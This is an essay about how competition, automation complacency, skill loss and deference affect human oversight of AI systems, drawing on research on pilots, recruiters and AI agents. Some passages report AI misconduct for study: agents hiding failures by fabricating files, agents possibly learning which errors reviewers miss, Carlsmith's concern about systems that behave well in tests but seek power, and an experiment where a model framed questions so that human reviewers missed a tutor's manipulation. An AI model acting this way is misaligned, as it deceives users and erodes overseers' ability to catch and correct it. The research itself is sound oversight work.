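In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that deployers usually do suffer the consequences of poor control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop it from turning into dangerous power. Many people who fear superintelligence instead assume that power will follow capability, and concentrate on giving AI systems the right aims.

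Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think limiting the power of AI systems is feasible because people grant that power by deploying them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that benefits and risks arise at deployment, where individuals, firms and governments can all intervene. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

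They expect deployers to demand a track record before they trust a system with anything important. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its makers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. They think market forces will be the main reason for this caution, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

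Narayanan and Kapoor also find that adoption is slow where mistakes are serious. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as forecasts of criminal risk. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They give safety as a major reason, since complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that used, as one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

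Yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the competition argument applies to the strictest kind of oversight, in which a person must approve every action. They write that the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the system is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They expect control to continue in other forms, such as audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic circuit breakers, and access limited to what the task requires. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI in these ways.

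They too expect AI systems to do more without a person approving each step. They disagree with Apollo's playbook mainly about permissions and affordances. They think deployers will keep these narrow, while the playbook predicts that deployers will widen them.

They accept that companies race to cut corners on safety, and list American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. In their account, each race happened because companies could leave others to pay for accidents, and such races end once regulation makes the companies pay. The charge of 5 in the two-firm game has the same effect as such regulation.

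### Who pays for the harm

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and was dragged 20 feet to the kerb. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), Cruise paid the victim a settlement of roughly $10 million, California regulators fined the company for being less than truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor credit much of the success of Cruise's rival Waymo to a stronger safety culture.

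The self-driving case covers one industry with a handful of firms, and regulators punished Cruise partly for misleading them. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* notes that Tesla, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as aggressive, operates robotaxis in Texas. Waymo, the careful firm that came out ahead, also runs cars with nobody at the wheel. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that safety benefits firms commercially than that autonomy stays low. It also shows that autonomy can fall quickly after a visible failure, as when Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving in June 2026.

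The charge works less well when harm is rare, comes late or falls on others. In each row below, dropping review causes the same average harm of 5, but the deployer expects to pay a different amount.

| Who pays, and when | Expected charge | Result in the two-firm game |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer pays for everything at once | 5 | Both keep review |
| Victims can trace only 40% of the harm to the deployer | 2 | Both drop review |
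| The whole bill comes in 10 years, and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year | 1.9 | Both drop review |
| There is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing 5,000, but the firm has only 200 to pay with | 0.2 | Both drop review |

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a case where the market failed. Researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so it is hard to hold any company responsible. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on such algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble social media and others to resemble transport.

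They also acknowledge that a company could be so large that its failure does catastrophic damage before the market can punish it, and they propose preventing such concentration. They treat the danger of an AI agent that escapes and copies itself as a question of misalignment, which they call the most speculative risk they discuss.

In his report, Carlsmith agrees that nobody will buy a cleaning robot that kills the cat. He worries instead about systems that are useful and behave well in every test, but would seek power in a situation the tests missed. Customers reject systems that make errors they can see. A system of the kind Carlsmith fears might make very few such errors, so customers would accept it and give it more autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers can catch it by examining a system's internals and using other AI. Much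 of the disagreement is therefore about how well developers can detect a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) raises a different objection, that slow adoption reveals something about institutions rather than about AI. It adds that parts of the 2025 essay are already out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed how much application code people still wrote by hand, but Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has since written about 90% of its own code. The point about institutions is a fair reply to the word "normal", but it matters less here, because institutions decide how much autonomy to grant. In software, people can also often test code and undo mistakes easily, so fast adoption there fits the view that adoption is slow where safety is critical.

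Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the charge will last. They expect companies that grow by replacing people to spend some of their new wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. Governments that get most of their revenue from taxing AI profits would also have less reason to listen to citizens. If lobbying cut the charge from 5 to 2.5, both firms in the game would drop review again. Companies that expect to automate a task also stop training people to do it, which would make it harder to bring reviewers back.

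Governments regulated mining and meatpacking even though those industries also had money and influence, which counts against this argument. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those economies still needed human workers, who could strike as well as vote. This makes the old cases weaker evidence about an economy that runs mostly on AI, but it doesn't affect what regulators can do while companies still depend on people.

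### Races for one large prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so more caution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

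If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team wins with probability 1/n. By lowering its safety level by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is s × e × ε/μ. The cut also costs the team ε/n, because it might have won anyway and now has a riskier AI. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

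s = μ / (e × n),

or they choose total safety if this comes to more than 1.

With μ at 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five still run a 60% risk. Knowing each other's capabilities increases the danger, raising the risk for two teams at maximum enmity from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

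Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include a fine, but one is easy to add. Suppose enmity is at its maximum and a team that causes a disaster must pay a fine as large as the prize. The equilibrium safety level then rises by 0.5, up to the limit of 1. In a race between two teams, both take full precautions. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.7, which leaves a 30% risk of disaster. A fine can therefore work even in a winner-takes-all race, provided the team can pay and someone survives the disaster to collect the money.

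The model describes building AI, and it applies to the autonomy of deployed systems only if deployers gain a decisive lead by dropping checks. That might be true of AI companies that use their own systems to speed up research, but it is not true of two firms that process invoices. Because the model assumes that caution slows a team down, it cannot show how much speed a firm loses by keeping its reviewers.

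### Competition between states

Two governments have no court above them that could charge them for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the harm to restrain them anyway, because accidents from careless adoption happen mainly at home. They compare AI to nuclear power, where local accidents led to a public backlash rather than an arms race. They leave military rivalry out of their analysis. They admit that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win. In 2025, however, they saw no rush to adopt AI carelessly in either the United States or China.

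In the two-firm game, a government that counts only harm to its own citizens behaves like a firm charged for only part of the harm it causes. If 40% of the harm falls at home, the charge drops from 5 to 2, and both governments loosen control. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points out that technological races push governments to take risks that also fall on their adversaries' citizens. American physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they still tested it in 1945, partly because the United States had feared a German bomb. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of a rival explains the start of the project better than the final decision. An international agreement could charge governments for the harm they cause abroad, but each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

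### What experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks. They ran a three-round Delphi study, a survey in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own, between September and November 2025. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning races between AI developers or states that make them more likely to release unsafe systems.

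Experts gave this risk a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if governments and organisations added no new safeguards. With pragmatic and cost-effective safeguards, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. The drop fits the idea that a well-designed charge can stop a race, but Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting estimates also had more room to fall.

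The study measures the opinions of specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Participants rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise. Some had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts. When all the participants picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The question also covered the reckless development and release of AI in general, so the study does not separately estimate how often competition leads deployers to stop reviewing what their systems do.

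## Experiments on people who supervise reliable machines

The single-firm models hold the reviewer's catch rate, d, constant as the AI improves. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have doubted this for decades. Their experiments suggest that people often check a machine less carefully once it has worked well for a while. If so, a reviewer can lose control of a system even when the firm still requires approval for everything.

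### The operator's leftover tasks

Engineers often automate a plant because they think its operators are slow and make mistakes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that this leaves the operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that the engineers did not know how to automate. The operators must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched the controls for a long time may be a beginner again, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel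 for this, which an operator called in by an alarm can't do.

According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also says that operators have "an impossible task" if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than they do, since they have no good way to judge which of its decisions to accept.

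*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants. It also describes a plant where operators resisted automation, and managers had to be present during the night shift to keep them from switching the process to manual.

The loss of Air France flight 447 in June 2009 closely fits Bainbridge's description. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half into the emergency, but the crew never identified the stall. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. A single crash cannot show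 how common such failures are, and automation may have prevented many other crashes.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less because it is usually right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. In the study, 40 people did a simulated flying task over four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked a set of gauges for faults, and they had to catch any fault the system missed.

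For some people, the system caught the same share of faults throughout, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the unchanging system were substantially worse at catching the faults it missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one such experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the system caught 14 at its high setting and 9 at its low setting. The researchers warned participants that it was not completely reliable. People whose system switched between settings soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose system stayed at one setting continued to catch few. The researchers then turned the system off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had used the unchanging system improved,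 but they still did worse than the other group.

Among people whose system's reliability stayed constant, those whose system missed seven faults in every block were no more alert than those whose system missed two. People in this experiment became complacent because the machine's performance was constant. Its level of reliability made no clear difference, so the result doesn't show that people check a more capable machine less. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem with systems that are at least 99% reliable, but they didn't test any.

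Complacency also disappeared in the 1993 paper when participants had only the gauges to monitor. They caught the system's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. A firm might therefore get better oversight by giving its reviewers fewer other duties. But in the 24-person experiment the system missed a fault every few minutes. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to monitoring where very little happens, which is closer to the situation of someone reviewing an AI system that makes one serious mistake a month.

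### Following the machine when it is wrong

Automation bias means trusting a machine's advice, or its silence, over other available evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) examines two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, a person misses an event because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person does what the machine recommends even though other instruments contradict it.

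*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights with 100 events in total, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right.

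| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one of the students with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one. On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling reviewers how often an AI system fails may therefore do little to make them catch its failures.

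Even so, students did better overall with the aid. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right, and about 6 fewer of the 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong. The aid would do more harm than good only if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one. That could easily be true in an aircraft or a power station, if the machine handles routine problems and fails on dangerous ones.

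The 12 events may also have been unusually easy. Students without the aid got nearly all of them right, compared with 82% of the other 88. The scoring was lenient too, since any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it. If a machine fails mostly on cases that people also find hard, unaided people would catch fewer of its errors, and relying on it would do less harm.

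Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. Similarly, a reviewer may sincerely report having checked an AI system's work when they did not.

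### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling. This would explain why the effect disappeared in people who only had to watch the gauges. It also means that checking less is partly sensible. A reviewer with 50 other tasks should spend less time on a reliable system than on an unreliable one, but it is a mistake to cut back too far.

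People's attention might also depend on how much of the task the machine does. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning criticise a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The meta-analysis found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over after a breakdown. The harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. AI agents make the same change when they go from answering questions to carrying out plans.

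Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured how well people took over after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning ran their own study with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. More automation left the operators' routine performance unchanged and improved their awareness of what the plant was doing. The researchers see little evidence that the trade-off holds in complex work.

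Their objection is a good reason not to apply the student results directly to a hospital or a bank. But a single experiment on takeover by professionals can't show that professionals are immune. Research on drivers is also inconclusive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation gave drivers an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as manual driving.

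### Losing the skill to check

Complacency can fade quickly, as it partly did when Parasuraman and colleagues turned their system off. Lost skill takes longer to recover, and telling people to pay attention will not restore it.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of such a loss in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied experienced doctors at four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting suspicious growths. The doctors still did some examinations without the tool, and in those they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than before the tool arrived.

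The study was observational and compared two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. It measured how well doctors find growths without the AI, not how well they catch the AI's mistakes. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths will probably also miss more of those that the AI misses, but the study didn't test this.

Bainbridge suspected that the effect would be worse for people who never learned the work by hand. The operators of the first automated plants had run the old ones manually, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack those skills. Studies of experienced doctors may therefore underestimate the problem for doctors who train with AI from the start.

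### From autopilots to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and some steps in its argument have much better support than others.

The best-supported step is that people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Shortcuts are also likely because a reviewer may have to follow the agent's plan, written reasoning, tool use and messages between its parts, all produced faster than anyone can read. Users who must approve one request after another may also stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

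The evidence that long use of agents erodes skill is less direct. Much of it comes from students and from people who used chatbots. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues call "initial evidence". Brain connectivity during essay writing is also very different from the ability to spot a bad database command.

Mitchell and colleagues infer the most worrying step, a "potential" feedback loop between training and review. Developers often train AI systems on signals of what users approve. If tired reviewers approve whatever looks fluent, training could reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, and reviewers would then look even less closely. Other researchers have found that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, which makes the loop plausible, but Mitchell and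 colleagues cite no study that observed the whole cycle. They also suggest that an agent could learn which failures its reviewer is likely to miss. They cite evidence that agents sometimes hide failures, for example by fabricating files, but an agent can do that without learning what a particular reviewer tends to miss.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The simulator experiments suggest that change could instead help reviewers, since people stayed more alert when a machine's reliability kept varying. But that reliability changed greatly every ten minutes, and reviewers might not notice the smaller differences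 between successive versions of an agent.

### Autonomy that nobody granted

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Suppose a clerk must approve every payment that an AI agent proposes. At first the agent gets 5% of payments wrong and the clerk catches 97% of the errors, the rate at which the unaided students caught the six unannounced events. Out of 10,000 payments, 15 wrong ones go through. A new version of the agent gets only 0.5% wrong, but the clerk has come to rely on it and now catches only 59% of the errors, the rate among students with the aid. About 20 wrong payments now go through, slightly more than before, even though the agent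 makes a tenth as many errors and the clerk must still approve every payment.

The size of the drop in the clerk's catch rate is an assumption. Skitka compared people with an aid to people without one, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no difference between the two constant levels of reliability they tried. Neither experiment measured how much a reviewer's catch rate falls when a good system becomes a very good one. If the clerk still caught 75% of errors, fewer wrong payments would go through than before.

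If reviewers catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as it improves, its autonomy can rise without the deployer deciding to raise it. The deployer might then officially end the review, because a reviewer who catches fewer errors is less useful.

Other people may still catch what the clerk misses. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can stop a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many. An auditor reviewing a month of payments might notice that the agent keeps paying one supplier twice. Systemic oversight helps with errors that repeat or that a firm can reverse, but it can't stop the first irreversible error.

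### Keeping reviewers able to catch errors

A firm can test directly whether a reviewer is still checking by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But the firm needs to plant many errors to get a useful estimate of the reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

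Planted errors may not do much to keep reviewers alert. In the 1992 experiment, a higher number of errors didn't by itself make people more alert. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In one study that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A firm could avoid some of these problems by removing planted errors before they take effect, but none of these studies tested this.

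There is better evidence for giving people regular turns at the work. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, participants took a monitoring task back from the machine for ten minutes. When the machine resumed the task, they caught more of its failures than people who had not had a turn. In an experiment described in the 1992 report, people alternated between manual and automatic control in ten-minute blocks and showed no lasting loss of manual performance. These experiments lasted hours at most, so they are weak evidence on whether occasional practice can preserve a skill for years.

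Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge also recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want reviewers to do some of their work without AI. Such practice takes up part of the time the AI was supposed to save a firm, and a competitor that skips it will look more efficient until something goes wrong.

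Training people about automation bias has had mixed results. In an experiment on two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One possible reason is that people can double-check an instruction from the machine but have nothing to prompt a check when it stays silent. The crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

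Designers can also make the machine easier to supervise. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to fix. She also thought that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, and grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

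A firm could also monitor its reviewers, for instance by checking whether they spend less time on each decision while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers could learn to game the measure. A reviewer who knows the firm records reading time can leave the page open for another minute.

All of these remedies cost money, and the spending may be hardest to justify for the best systems. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. A manager looking for savings would see an expensive programme for emergencies that almost never happen.

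## Deferring to an AI that is better than its judges

Deference means accepting an AI system's judgment because it seems better than one's own, without being able to check it. A doctor defers when he or she studies a scan, disagrees with the AI and follows it anyway because it has been right more often. This differs from the complacency of a clerk who approves payments without reading them. Telling the doctor to pay more attention would not help, because the doctor already is.

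The argument for deference applies when an AI is right more often than its reviewer and the reviewer cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. A reviewer who overrules the AI will then usually replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the deployer gets better results by removing the reviewer's veto.

### A yes-or-no question

An AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 95% right, while a reviewer gets 80% of the same questions right. Their errors are independent, so a question that one gets wrong is no harder than usual for the other.

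| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 190 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 10 |

The AI and the reviewer disagree on 230 questions, or 23%, and the AI is right on 190 of those, or about 83%. Overall accuracy is 80% if the reviewer always decides these disputes, 95% if the reviewer always defers to the AI, and 87.5% if a coin toss settles each one.

To beat the AI's 95% accuracy, the reviewer has to know when to overrule it. If their errors are independent, the reviewer should do so only on questions where they are more than 95% likely to be right. Suppose a reviewer is 99% accurate on half of the questions and 61% accurate on the rest, and knows which half is which. By overruling the AI only on the first half, they can raise accuracy to 97%. So a reviewer who is much worse than the AI on average can still help, but there is less room to help as the AI improves. If the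 AI is right 99% of the time, it is right in 96% of its disputes with this reviewer, who can no longer improve on its accuracy.

The same table also supports keeping a person involved. The disputed cases include 40 of the AI's 50 errors, so disagreement is a good way to find cases that need a second check, even if the reviewer should not make the final decision. If a slower second check settled 99% of disputes correctly, accuracy would rise to 98.8%.

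Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Suppose the AI and a reviewer each judge whether to make an irreversible transfer, and "yes" and "no" are right equally often. When the AI says yes and the reviewer says no, the AI is still right 83% of the time. But the deployer should follow the reviewer if a wrong yes does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a wrong no.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

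Athey and colleagues' model predicted that people would try less hard alongside a better AI. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick out applicants with strong mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI whose accuracy was about 75%, about 85% or perfect, and they knew roughly how accurate it was.

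| AI provided | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent nearly 40% less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the worse AI seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them lazy.

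Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better results from a worse AI, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 75% and 74% correct decisions could easily be chance. Recruiters with the worse AI did better on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The better AI was 85% accurate alone, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time, so removing them would have gained the firm about ten percentage points of accuracy. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the descriptions of the two AIs that recruiters read differed only slightly and the result barely reached statistical significance. Collins is more confident about the effect on time and effort, but argues that nobody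 can tell what caused the recruiters' response, because the descriptions differed in several words as well as in the stated accuracy.

Even recruiters who knew their AI was right more than 99% of the time overruled it on about 15% of applications. They had little to add, since they knew only what was in the applicants' files. A recruiter who has met the candidate might do better.

### When a person and an AI beat either alone

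*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each combination of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations of a person and an AI beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations where the person was better than the AI, and fell short of it by 0.54 where the AI was better. This difference matters more for deference than the average does. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting an AI's mistakes. If so, reviewers lose the ability to correct an AI at about the time it overtakes them.

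Most of these experiments used older, narrower AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, and that human-AI combinations did worse at making decisions but better at creating content. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis by the same researchers, still finds an average loss of 0.35 standard deviations across 171 comparisons. Combinations still do much better than people working alone, so a firm can be pleased with its AI-assisted staff without noticing that the AI would do better alone.

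Results vary widely between studies, and some of the loss may come from study design. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies in the original meta-analysis and finds that most overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. Without that feedback, people cannot learn when to distrust the AI. Human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone in studies that gave both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, but tended to do worse in studies that gave explanations without feedback. This is a correlation across studies, and nobody has yet confirmed it by varying the feedback directly. Many reviewers at work also lack feedback, such as recruiters, who rarely find out how a rejected candidate would have performed.

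### Can people tell when the AI is wrong?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared about 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the same questions, which covered science, logic, reading, fact-finding and spotting deception. The AI got 69% right, and the majority answer of the people who saw each question was right 50% of the time. Using people's answers only where the AI seemed unsure raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

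The gain was small partly because people and the AI often failed on the same questions. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, compared with about 15% if their errors had been independent. If the reviewer in the earlier example were right on only 20 of the 50 questions the AI gets wrong, instead of 40, but still got 800 right overall, the AI would be right in 89% of disputes. That would strengthen the case for deferring to it. But 30 errors would pass without objection, up from 10, so agreement between the two would be less reassuring.

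In another part of the study, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on the questions where the AI was least confident. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions were right 25% of the time, compared with 19% for people who saw none, a difference that could be chance. The AI's mistakes therefore did not measurably reduce their accuracy, but people could not correct many of those mistakes with or without suggestions. The participants were online workers without special expertise, and specialists might have caught more.

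A reviewer's ability to spot errors also depends on the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence predicted whether they were correct. When confidence was a better predictor, people more often outperformed both the AI and their own unaided judgment. A deployer could therefore improve oversight by choosing an AI whose confidence reliably indicates when it may be wrong.

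Using an AI's confidence to decide when to defer to it may not work where oversight matters most. Xu and colleagues found that when a model judged whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. People were still useful on some of these cases. In one set of conversations where an AI tutor might have been trying to manipulate its user, people judged 83% correctly and the AI judge 82%, but they made almost entirely different mistakes. People noticed when the tutor was trying to get someone's email address, while the AI judge detected suspicious links.

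They lost this advantage when the AI divided up the work. Xu and colleagues had the model split each difficult question into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. In one conversation, the tutor was trying to get its user to click a malicious link during a gardening lesson. The model wrote ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was suspicious. With this method, every answer on the deception cases was wrong. Participants had formal authority over their share of the questions, but the AI had chosen those questions.

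### Which cases to hand over

A deployer can also let the AI decide some cases and give the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studies how best to divide them. About 1,500 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could see how likely GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024, rated each statement to be true. When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they would have done better by copying its answer.

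The best rule let the AI decide when its estimated probability of truth was below 33% or above 69%, and left the other cases to people. In a second experiment with new participants, this rule produced 74.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who saw the AI's estimate and had the final say. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases left to them made almost no difference.

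Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 frontier model with web access, replaced GPT-4o and people responded to its estimates in the same way.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of cases the best rule leaves to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from leaving those cases to people | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

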